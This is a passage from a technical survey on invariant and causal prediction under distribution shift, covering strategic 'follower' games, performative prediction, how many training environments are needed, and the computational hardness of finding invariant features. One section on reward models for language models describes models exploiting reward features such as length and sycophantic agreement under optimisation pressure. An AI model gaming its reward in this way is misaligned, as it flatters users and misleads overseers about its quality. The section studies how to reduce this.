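The results on real data were less clear. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, using 17,379 records from two years. They drew a plausible diagram, marked humidity, temperature and wind speed as changeable between seasons, and tested each method on a season left out of its training data. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Its average squared error over all eight was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression, 33.5 for anchor regression and 38.3 for the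 invariant-subset method. The diagram may have been wrong, since nobody knows the true one for bike rentals. The seasonal changes may also have been too mild to justify the protection. Either or both could explain the modest result.

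## Interventions made in response to the predictor

The test interventions considered so far do not depend on the predictor. In many applications, though, people learn how a predictor uses their inputs and change those inputs to get a better result. The intervention then depends on the deployed predictor, and it need not resemble anything in the training data.

Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that prices car policies by the predicted probability of a claim. The predictor uses the car's colour and number of safety features, both of which are correlated with claims. A customer who can request quotes on a website may install more safety features, which lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, or choose a different colour, which may lower only the prediction. Colour cannot be an effect of the claim, because the customer chooses it first. More plausibly,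 a hidden trait such as a taste for risk influences both. Changing the colour still poses the same problem as changing a child of the target, because it can change the prediction without affecting claims.

One example comes from US credit scoring. An authorised user of a credit card can spend on it without being liable for the debt, and the card's history appears in their credit record. Some companies charge a fee to add applicants to a stranger's well-kept account, which improves their record but not their repayment behaviour. According to an estimate that Kühne and colleagues cite, one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a higher credit band. In 2007, the score developer FICO announced that it would ignore authorised-user accounts, but after warnings that this might break a lending regulation, it reduced their weight instead. Ignoring them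 would have made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but would have made predictions worse for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

### A game between leader and follower

Kühne and colleagues describe such situations as a prediction-intervention game:

1. The leader chooses a predictor f using data from before anyone has responded to it.
2. The follower observes f and chooses the environment e with the highest payoff V_e(f), among all environments that the allowed interventions can produce.
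3. The leader incurs the risk R^e(f) in that environment.

If E*(f) is the set of the follower's best choices, the leader's problem is to

minimise over f: max over e in E*(f) of R^e(f).

The follower may change the mechanisms of specified inputs but never that of the target Y. One follower can also represent a whole population, because if each person chooses their own input values based on what they observe, the combined effect is the same as a single change to the mechanisms.

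To turn the running example into a game, let X₁ and N have variance 10 and M variance 1, and suppose the follower can add δ to the child X₂. The follower's payoff is the prediction minus δ²/20. Under the rule aX₁ + bX₂, the shift raises the prediction by bδ, so the best choice is δ = 10b. The table shows the results for three rules.

| Rule | Follower's shift in X₂ | Risk before the shift | Risk after the shift |
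|---|---|---|---|
| X₁/11 + 10X₂/11 (best on the original data) | 9.1 | 0.91 | 69.2 |
| 0.68X₁ + 0.32X₂ | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| X₁ (parent rule) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Reducing the weight on X₂ makes the prediction less sensitive to a shift and gives the follower less reason to make one. Among rules without a constant term, the middle rule has the lowest risk after the shift. A leader who knows the follower's cost can do better by subtracting 8.3 from the first rule, which cancels the expected shift and brings the risk back to 0.91. If the follower shifts the parent X₁ instead, Y rises by the same amount and the parent rule remains correct, as with the safety features.

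### When stable children help the leader

The stable blanket keeps the children of Y that nobody can change, and its risk is never higher than that of the parents in the same environment. That does not settle the game, because two predictors can lead the follower to choose different environments. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents for two kinds of follower. One is an adversary, whose payoff is the leader's risk. The other has the payoff

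V_e(f) = E_e[α + βf(X) − c_e(X)],

where α and β are constants and the cost c_e does not depend on f. This covers anyone who wants a high or low prediction and pays to change the inputs.

The proof for the second kind uses the fact that both predictors give the average of Y given an invariant set, so their mean prediction equals the mean of Y in every environment. The follower therefore has the same payoffs, and the same best choices, under both predictors. In any environment the follower chooses, the stable blanket has a risk no higher than the parents.

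With other payoffs, the order can reverse, and the parent rule can have a lower error than the stable blanket. In one counterexample, the follower sets the parent X₁ to 0 or 1, and Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 or 1/3 respectively. A child X₂ = X₁Y equals Y when X₁ = 1 and is always 0 when X₁ = 0. The follower wants the average squared prediction to be small. Under the parent rule, it chooses X₁ = 1, and the leader's squared error is 2/9, or about 0.22. The stable blanket includes X₂ and would predict Y perfectly at X₁ = 1, but those predictions have a larger average square than those at X₁ = 0. The follower therefore chooses X₁ = 0, where the error is 0.25.

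If the leader doesn't know the follower's payoff, the worst-case risk over all allowed interventions is still an upper limit on the leader's risk. The stable blanket minimises this limit under the two conditions given earlier. For every causal graph in which an unchanged child of Y is a descendant of an intervened child of Y, Kühne and colleagues construct a model in which some other rule has a lower squared error than the stable blanket in every environment.

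A learned representation can satisfy IRM's condition in training and still fail in the game. Suppose that A ← Y + δ + noise is a child of Y, while B ← δ + noise is not. Y and both noise terms have variance 1, and the training environments differ only in δ. The difference A − B does not depend on δ, so the rule (A − B)/3 is invariant in training, with a risk of 2/3. The stable blanket is empty, so predicting from it gives a risk of 1. If a follower now replaces A with unrelated noise of variance 1 and leaves B unchanged, the risk of the learned rule rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9. The rule fails because it relies on A and B shifting together, as they did in every training environment.

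A follower might not make this replacement. With δ = −1, replacing A raises the average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so a follower who wants low predictions would leave A alone, and the leader's risk would stay at 2/3. The worst-case risk of the learned rule is 4/3, so a leader who guards against the worst case would choose the stable blanket and do worse against this follower than with the learned rule.

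Followers may also base their changes on information that was not an input to the original mechanism, which adds arrows to the causal graph. The leader can still determine the stable blanket from the training graph if this new information excludes Y, its intervened children and their descendants, and if the new arrows create no loops. These conditions are reasonable when people alter an application before submitting it, but less so when they change one feature, watch how the system responds and then change another.

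### Simulated followers and a light tunnel

In their simulations, Kühne and colleagues used five inputs: two parents of Y, an unchanged child X₃, another child X₄, and an effect of X₄. The follower could shift X₄ and one of the parents. Small neural networks set the shifts, up to a fixed size, and were trained either to maximise the leader's squared error or to minimise the average prediction. The leader used the exact best predictor for each set of inputs in a linear model.

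When nobody intervenes, the model's equations imply a risk of 0.16 for the predictor that uses the parents, 0.083 for the one that uses the stable blanket and 0.016 for the one that uses all five inputs. The follower could not change the risk of the parent or stable-blanket predictors, but the five-input predictor became much worse as the allowed shifts grew. By the same equations, a constant shift of about 0.45 in X₄ cancels the five-input predictor's advantage over the stable blanket, and a shift of 1 raises its risk to 0.35.

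In a non-linear version, the leader trained neural networks on 50,000 observations. The stable blanket again did better than the parents, but the errors of both rose slightly as the follower gained more freedom. For the parents, the whole increase was estimation error, as the follower moved the data towards values where the network fitted badly. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the increase arose because the follower moved Y to values where X₃ is less informative. Larger training samples made both predictors steadier but did not stabilise the one that used all the inputs.

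The light tunnel from the earlier discussion of hidden variables was also the setting for a game. The follower tried to lower the average predicted probability that the target was 1 by choosing among up to 49 combinations of settings for a polariser and an infrared lamp near the third pair of sensors. The settings used in training made a high reading on the third infrared sensor a sign that the target was 1, but some of the follower's options reversed that relation. The follower compared the options using 500 measurements of the inputs and did not need to see the target.

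Only the predictor with access to all the inputs gave the follower much influence over the average prediction, and it had the highest error when many settings were available. Stabilised classification and a random forest that used the same inputs tied for the lowest error once the follower could choose among at least five settings. The relation between the target and the third pair of sensors had varied across the training environments, so the training data contained evidence against using those inputs. The experiment did not test a follower who changes a child of the target that had been stable throughout training.

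### What the predictor's owner must know

Strategic classification studies the same problem with stronger assumptions about the follower. A person with features x changes them to the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c is the cost of the change. An owner who knows c can calculate this response in advance, as the leader did above by subtracting 8.3.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) considers cases where changing some of the features also changes the target. People's responses to the predictor then alter both the distribution of the inputs and their relation to Y. Learning settles after one round in ordinary strategic classification, but it may not when responses have causal effects. Horowitz and Rosenfeld add a penalty that encourages people to move into regions with little data, where their outcomes can be used to improve the model. They tested this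 on real data with simulated responses. Other causal versions deploy several predictors to learn how people respond. Separating real improvement from gaming is difficult with any of these methods. Kühne and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Miller, Milli and Hardt that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding the directions of the arrows in the causal graph.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about why the data change. They represent the response as an unknown function that maps the deployed predictor to a new data distribution. A predictor is performatively stable if it is optimal for the data that its own deployment produces. The predictor's owner looks for a stable one by retraining repeatedly, and the paper gives conditions under which this converges.

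In the running example with costly shifts, one round of retraining is enough. The first deployment has a risk of 69.2, but refitting on the shifted data subtracts the missing 8.3. The follower's best shift depends only on the weight of X₂, which has not changed, so the new rule is stable, with a risk of 0.91. In other cases, retraining can cycle. Suppose people overwrite X₂ with an unrelated value whenever the predictor gives it a large weight. Retraining then drops X₂, people stop changing it, and the next round restores it.

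| Approach | What the owner needs | When the owner learns about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | The cost of changing features | Before deployment, by assumption |
| Causal strategic classification | The cost or trial deployments, and a model of how changes affect the target | Before deployment or during trials |
| Performative prediction | New data after each deployment | After each deployment |
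| Prediction-intervention game | The inputs that people can change, and either the causal graph or several training environments | Not needed for the guarantees |

Performative prediction also covers cases in which a prediction directly affects the outcome. For example, a low credit score can raise a borrower's interest rate and so make default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when data are sufficient to identify such effects. The game excludes these effects because they change the mechanism of Y.

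### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train them on human ratings. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score r for each response so that

P(first response preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This objective has the same form as the follower's payoff above, a prediction minus a cost. The language model is also an unusually powerful follower because it controls every feature of the response. No child of the target would be safe from it, so the stable blanket would shrink to the parents.

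Longer responses tend to get better ratings, and so do responses that agree with the user. Neither length nor agreement can be an effect of the rating, since the response exists before anyone rates it. Researchers instead draw several other relations:

- Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw an arrow from length to the rating, because raters may be biased towards long responses.
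- *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) has a similar arrow for features of a written argument that influence both the reasoning steps and their labels.
- A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a hidden variable, user engagement, that drives both the quality and the length of the response.
- Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the true reward depends only on qualities such as factual accuracy. Other features may be associated with these in various ways. A clearer answer may be longer, for example.

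If raters like length for its own sake, length is a parent of the rating. A method that correctly finds the causes of the rating will keep length, and the relation will look stable as long as all raters share the bias. Removing length then requires deciding that the real target is quality and that the rating is a flawed measure of it. Comparing environments can help only if the bias varies between them.

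Neither of the two methods with the most detailed results uses the IRM penalty. Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that the reward would stay the same if only the unwanted feature were different. They cannot observe these counterfactuals, so they use maximum mean discrepancy to penalise differences in the distribution of rewards between groups of responses, such as short and long ones. The unconditional version compares the groups across all responses, while the conditional version compares them separately within preferred and rejected responses.

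To test agreement, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters using each reward model, then sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

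This procedure generates the phrase from the preference label, so the phrase is a child of the label, like digit colour in Colored MNIST, despite the arrow in their diagram. That may explain why the conditional version did better. Good content predicts the label and the label predicts the phrase, so even a reward based purely on content is associated with the phrase overall, though not within the preferred responses or within the rejected ones. The test is also narrower than sycophancy in general, because the user in the prompt template always suggests the correct answer. The experiment therefore measures a verbal habit rather than agreement with false beliefs.

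Which version of the penalty worked better depended on the task. In another test, the language model classified reviews as positive or not, after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For restaurant reviews and the concept of price, the conditional penalty cut a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews that mention price from 71% to 99%. For film reviews and the concept of music, it cut the bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional penalty cut the bias on film reviews only to 9.5, but raised accuracy to 88%.

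Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, changes the training data instead. It uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, then to rewrite answers so that one quality becomes better or worse. These pairs teach the reward model what should affect the score. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answers it. This discourages the reward model from scoring answers on length or style, without anyone having to list the unwanted features in advance. The supporting theorem assumes that unwanted features are not effects of the wanted ones. The unrelated questions are partly meant for cases where that assumption fails, such as when clarity affects length.

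On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, one version of Crome scored 87.8% on average, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. With a different type of reward model, Crome scored 65.8% on difficult chat questions, below RRM's 69.2%. Rewording the test without changing its meaning still reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%.

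Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of N responses to 2,985 prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes N as a control on optimisation pressure, because a larger N selects more extreme scores. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary model's in 28.1% of cases at N = 4 and the reverse in 13.9%, with ties in the rest. At N = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that were not ties at both settings, so its relative advantage stayed about the same as the pressure increased. Picking the best of 32 responses applies much less pressure than training a language model to produce high-scoring responses.

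A language model can still exploit other features of a reward that ignores length. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model that separates causal from non-causal features gave nearly the same average score to mathematical answers of every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias redirects optimisation towards others correlated with it, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. Users also sometimes want longer answers. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two standard corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer response.

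## How many environments are needed and how they must differ

An invariant predictor can include a child of the target that changes between training environments if there are too few environments to rule it out. In the running example, suppose X₁ and N both have variance 10, and the environments differ in how strongly Y affects its child, with X₂ ← cY + M, where M has variance 1. In the first training environment c = 1, and in the second c = 2. The parent rule has a risk of 10 in both.

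### Two environments against three

A linear rule aX₁ + bX₂ passes the IRMv1 test in an environment if rescaling its output would not lower the risk there. In this example, the condition is

20b²c² − 20b(1 − a)c + 10a(a − 1) + b² = 0.

If b isn't zero, this is a quadratic equation in c, so two values of c can satisfy it. For example, c = 1 and c = 2 both satisfy it when a = −13/17 and b = 10/17. Because every variable is normally distributed with mean zero, the average of Y given this rule's output equals the output in both environments. The rule is therefore invariant under both the full definition of IRM and the practical penalty.

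The table compares it with the parent rule, the rule that V-REx approaches as its penalty grows, and the ERM rule. The last column is for a test environment that reverses the effect of Y on X₂.

| Rule | Risk at c = 1 | Risk at c = 2 | Average training risk | Risk at c = −1 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent rule: X₁ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other invariant rule: −13X₁/17 + 10X₂/17 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 10 | 80.9 |
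| V-REx: 4X₁/17 + 10X₂/17 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 43.9 |
| ERM: 4X₁/19 + 10X₂/19 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 40.9 |

The two invariant rules have the same average risk, so IRM's objective does not favour either. If IRM selects the one that uses the child, the test risk is about twice that of ordinary training. The average risks are equal only because X₁ and N happen to have equal variances. If X₁ had variance 8, two invariant rules would use the child, each with an average risk of 9, and IRM would select either of them over the parent rule.

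The V-REx penalty separates the two invariant rules because, of the two, only the parent rule has the same risk in both environments. But V-REx then finds a third rule that also uses the child and has equal risks with a much lower average risk. Two environments are too few for either IRM or V-REx.

A third value of c solves the problem for both. A quadratic equation that holds for three values of c must have all coefficients equal to zero, so b = 0 and a(a − 1) = 0, which leaves only the parent rule and the zero rule. The risk is also quadratic in c, so three equal risks force b = 0. When the environments differed in s instead of c, two were enough for IRM because the condition was linear in s.

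Any third value of c works with unlimited data, but one close to the first two gives only weak evidence. For the invariant rule that uses the child, the IRMv1 penalty in the third environment is 2.3 at c = 2.1 and 766 at c = 3.

### Why a search over subsets can need fewer

ICP would not fail in this way. From c = 1 to c = 2, the coefficients on {X₁, X₂} change from (1/11, 10/11) to (1/41, 20/41), and the coefficient on {X₂} alone changes from 20/21 to 40/81. Only {X₁} and the empty set pass, so two environments are enough to identify {X₁} as the most predictive invariant set. ICP has only four subsets to test here, whereas a method that builds its own features has to rule out every mixture of X₁ and X₂.

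*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) gives a general condition under which data identify the true invariant set of inputs in a linear model. The condition concerns any input outside that set that helps to predict the remaining error in the pooled data. A regression that includes such an input must have different best coefficients in at least two environments. When this condition holds, a fixed number of environments can be enough, however many inputs there are.

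Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, discuss an example that breaks the condition. Y has variance 1, half of it from its parent, and its child is X₂ ← cY + M, with c = 1/2 in one environment and c = 2 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from the child alone is c/(c² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. A method that compares only coefficients would therefore treat the child as equally stable as the parent. ICP would reject the child because the residual variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Such coincidences need special values of c, and Gu and colleagues note that interventions on the inputs almost never produce them.

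### Counting environments for learned features

For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient number of environments. Suppose that the input has d dimensions and the representation Φ keeps r of them. They require more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, in what they call linear general position. This condition concerns every rule that differs from the causal one. At each such rule, the gradients of the risk in the different environments must together span more than d − r dimensions.

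The argument works because a representation that keeps r dimensions discards d − r. If the final rule is optimal in every environment, no adjustment to the r features can lower the risk in any of them, so every gradient must lie within the discarded dimensions. Gradients that span more than d − r dimensions cannot all lie there, which leaves only the causal rule. In the opening example, the gradients of the misleading rule at c = 1 and c = 2 are parallel, so both lie in the single discarded dimension. At any third value of c, the gradient points in a different direction.

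With 100 inputs, the formula requires more than 199 environments for one feature, more than 100 for ten and more than 52 for fifty. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic. Their synthetic experiment had 20 inputs, ten of them causes, so the formula would require more than 12 environments, but they used three. They suggest that two environments are enough in many problems, because only the causal features can have the same relation to the target in both. The theorem does not identify which problems these are.

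### More environments than changing features

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a sharper answer for classification. In their model, a label y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. It generates two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I).

The invariant features z_c have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the environmental features z_e differ between environments. The model's input is some mixture of the two groups. In this setup, both groups are effects of the label, and interventions change only the environmental features, in training and at test. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that z_c could equally be a cause of the label, since the data look the same either way.

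Let d_e be the number of environmental features and E the number of training environments. For linear mixtures and linear representations, their theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_e, then under mild non-degeneracy conditions every invariant predictor other than a constant one ignores the environmental features. The IRM optimum is then the best predictor based on z_c.
- If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some invariant predictor uses the environmental features and has a strictly lower risk than the best predictor based on z_c. The IRM optimum therefore relies on features that may fail at test.

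The second part follows from choosing weights p so that p·μ_e is proportional to σ_e² in every environment. This gives one linear equation per environment with d_e unknowns, so a solution exists when E ≤ d_e. The mean of the combined feature p·z_e is then proportional to its variance. For two normal distributions with opposite means, the best coefficient is twice the mean divided by the variance, so it is the same in every environment.

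Suppose, for example, that two environmental features each have variance 1, and their means are (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is always 4. The sum alone predicts the label correctly 99.8% of the time. If the one invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, it alone is right only 84% of the time. IRM would select the sum over the invariant feature, and a combination of both over either one. If the means are then (−3, −1) in a test environment, the sum is right 0.2% of the time.

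Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such purely environmental predictors can beat the invariant one whenever the combined feature separates the classes more clearly than z_c does and the classes are not too unbalanced. In their simulations, this remained possible until the number of environments was close to the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant features. They extend their results to several alternative penalties, including V-REx.

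With 10 invariant and 100 environmental features, their threshold is more than 100 environments, while the earlier one is more than 111. The gap is much larger for images, because the earlier formula depends on the number of pixels. If those 110 features generated an image of 10,000 pixels, a ten-dimensional representation would need nearly 11,000 environments under the earlier formula and just over 100 under theirs, which is still more than most data sets have.

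Having just more environments than the threshold isn't always enough. Suppose there is one environmental feature, z_e, with mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second, and one invariant feature, z_c, with mean 1 and variance 1. The combination 2.41z_c + z_e has a best coefficient of 1 in both environments. It is right 90% of the time in the first environment and 93% in the second, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. This case has more environments than environmental features, so the theorem's non-degeneracy conditions would have to exclude it. As in the opening example, adding one more environment generally removes the misleading rule.

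### Methods that need fewer environments

These thresholds apply to IRM and similar objectives, but other methods can work with fewer environments. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) uses the same type of model and looks for directions in which the features have the same distribution within each class. Comparing class means requires a number of environments proportional to the number of environmental features, d_e, as IRM does, but comparing covariances requires only a constant number. An extended version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), shows that having more classes reduces the number of environments needed to compare means, because each class has its own mean. With k classes, about d_e/k + 1 environments are enough.

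Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the covariances of the environmental features contain a random component in every environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into groups and works through them one group at a time:

1. Find the largest set of directions in which the covariance of the features, given the label, matches across the group.
2. Discard all other directions.
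3. Repeat with the next group until only as many directions remain as there are invariant features.

A combination of environmental features may match by chance within one group of environments but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the environmental directions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e, the number of environmental features. Under the same assumptions, IRM can fail if there are d_e or fewer environments.

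These methods need fewer environments because they make a stronger assumption than IRM does, that the distribution of the invariant features given the label stays the same. Like the matching penalties described earlier, they may therefore discard causes of the target whose distribution changes between environments. Chen and colleagues also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but they describe it as extremely brittle.

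### Diversity matters as well as number

In the example with two environmental features, adding a third environment with means (3, 3) reveals that the sum of the features is not invariant, because its mean rises from 4 to 6. An environment with means (2, 2) would not reveal this, because the sum would still have mean 4. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of this kind of difference between environments.

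The first is the separation γ. It takes the feature whose average, given the invariant features, differs most between environments, and measures the size of that difference. A large γ shows that at least one feature changes a lot, but it does not show that every combination of features changes. The second measure does. Suppose that each environment generates the changing features as μ_eY plus noise, which makes them intervened children of the target in training. Zhou and colleagues define the matrix

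F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

summed over all pairs of environments. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the environments vary along the direction in which they vary least. If it is zero, some combination of features has the same relation to the target in every environment.

| Means in the training environments | Separation γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (1, 3) | 2 | 0 |
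| (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3) | 2 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues prove that for linear models with normal noise, a positive smallest eigenvalue is enough to identify the invariant features, apart from exceptional cases. The eigenvalue can be positive only if there is at least one more environment than there are changing features, which agrees with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Two environments are enough in the opening example by this criterion, because Zhou and colleagues compare the whole distribution of Y given the features, not only its average. The misleading rule has an error variance of 15.9 in one environment and 4.1 in the other, so their criterion rejects it.

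Diversity also determines how much data each environment must supply. If d is the number of dimensions, k the number of invariant ones and |E| the number of environments, the critical sample size per environment is

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

Below about half this size, every estimator has a large error in the worst case. Above about twice this size, a suitable estimator has a squared error proportional to 1/(n|E|γ²). Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data required. Since n* is inversely proportional to |E|, the total data required depends on γ and the dimensions but not on the number of environments. Once the environments differ in every relevant direction, dividing the same data among more of them helps only if the new ones differ more.

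The result assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F grows at least in proportion to γ², and that the problem is statistically well behaved near the right answer. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* proves a similar result for a Bayesian version of invariant prediction, whose estimates concentrate faster on the true invariant set when the environments differ more.

In simulations with 20 inputs, four of them invariant, Zhou and colleagues measured what fraction of the invariant inputs a method found. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the fraction from 20%, which is what random selection would give, to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the fraction from 70% to 100%. The standard set-up had four environments for 16 changing inputs, whereas the theorem requires 17 environments. As in the comparison with ICP, selecting individual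 inputs is easier than finding an arbitrary combination.

### Diversity on image benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also varied diversity in image data. For coloured digits, they changed the gap between the colour flip rates of the training environments. For Waterbirds, a benchmark for classifying birds whose type is correlated with a land or water background, they reduced this correlation from 0.9 to 0. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images.

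| Data and method | Low diversity (%) | High diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ERM | 54 | 76 |
| Coloured digits, IRM | 61 | 84 |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68 | 84 |
| Waterbirds, IRM | 74 | 86 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 79 | 87 |

Group DRO minimises the highest risk over labelled groups of training images. All the methods improved with diversity, and ordinary training (ERM) gained about as much as IRM. IRM's lead over ERM grew from 7 to 8 points on the digits but shrank from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. In the low-diversity setting on the digits, the flip rates were identical. According to the theory, invariance then gives no evidence against using colour, so IRM's 7-point lead in that setting must have another source.

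The Waterbirds comparison is weaker evidence about diversity, because it also removes the misleading correlation from the training data. A classifier trained where birds and backgrounds are unrelated gains little from using the background, whatever the training method. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is only a proxy for γ.

They recommend a simple check before blaming the training method for a failure. The check involves training a model with ERM and calculating the range of each learned feature's correlation with the label across environments. If the median of these ranges is small, collecting more varied environments is likely to help more than collecting further data from similar ones. On the digits, the median was 0.12 in the low-diversity setting and 0.45 in the high-diversity one. The check cannot distinguish a truly stable feature from an effect of the label that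 was not intervened on in any of the environments.

### The cost of the search

Even if the environments are varied enough to identify the invariant set, finding it may take too long. Gu and colleagues study the simplest version of the problem, with two environments, linear regression and exactly known variances and covariances. They ask whether any subset of the inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments.

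They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the number of inputs would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. It converts each list into a pair of covariance matrices whose invariant sets correspond to the solutions.

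The problem stays hard even when the data identify the best invariant set, so the difficulty does not come from having many invariant sets to choose between. The proof of this result uses a randomised reduction. The problem also stays hard when the method compares whole distributions, as ICP does, when each input is correlated with only a few others, and when every non-invariant set differs substantially between environments. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable approximation to the coefficients either. Ordinary variable selection is easier because efficient methods can predict well even if they select the wrong variables.

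NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and typical data may be much easier. Gu and colleagues therefore propose an estimator with a limited search. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error:

γ Σ w_k(j)|β_j|.

Here γ is the strength of the penalty, not the separation, and β_j is the coefficient of input j. The weight w_k(j) is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the regression includes input j, and k limits the computation used to find these weights. With a small k, the method recovers the causal coefficients if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. If k equals the number of inputs, the method needs no condition beyond the one in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, but the computation is again exponential. Intermediate values of γ give a compromise between ERM and the causal rule, which is useful when future changes are moderate.

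The hardness result of Zhou and colleagues applies to randomly generated problems, not only the worst case, but it requires an additional assumption. They assume that there are prediction problems in which a few of many inputs determine the target, and that exhaustive search can find those inputs from a reasonable number of samples but no efficient algorithm can. They then add one child of the target whose strength differs between two environments. An efficient method for finding the invariant direction would solve the original problem, so no such method exists if the assumption is true.

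The assumption is plausible because related problems of finding hidden patterns in random data appear to be hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from the usual conjectures about those problems. In their construction, the changing child is easy to spot from its covariance with the target, but the inputs that predict at all are hard to find. The result shows that invariant learning can be hard because ordinary prediction is hard. The theorem of Gu and colleagues is more informative about the difficulty of invariance itself.

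In simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which efficient methods work. One is that simple statistics, such as each feature's correlation with the label, separate the stable features from the changing ones. They consider the coloured digits and Waterbirds close to meeting this condition.

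### When nobody has labelled the environments

Many data sets have no environment labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, a method that tries to create them. EIIL first trains an ordinary reference model and divides the examples into two environments chosen to maximise that model's violation of invariance. It then applies an invariant learning method, such as IRM, to these environments (*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, 2023).

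If the reference model relies entirely on colour, the division puts digits whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in one and is always wrong in the other, a far larger contrast than in the original environments, where it is right 80% and 90% of the time. But if the reference model relies on shape, the same procedure makes shape look unstable. EIIL generalised better than IRM when the digits had more than 20% label noise, but it generalised poorly when they had less than 10%, because ERM then relied mainly on shape.

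Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that no method can avoid this dependence on assumptions. They describe two ways to generate pooled data with a binary label, a shape and a colour:

- Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. Shape matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

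In each case, the environments are equally large, and shape and colour are independent given the label. After pooling, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in both cases, so the pooled data are identical. A method given only the pooled data must therefore return the same answer in both cases, and if that answer uses only the stable feature in one case, it uses only the unstable feature in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative description exists for pooled data in general.

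They tested this with digit images. In the test environment, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable (%) | Test accuracy when colour is stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

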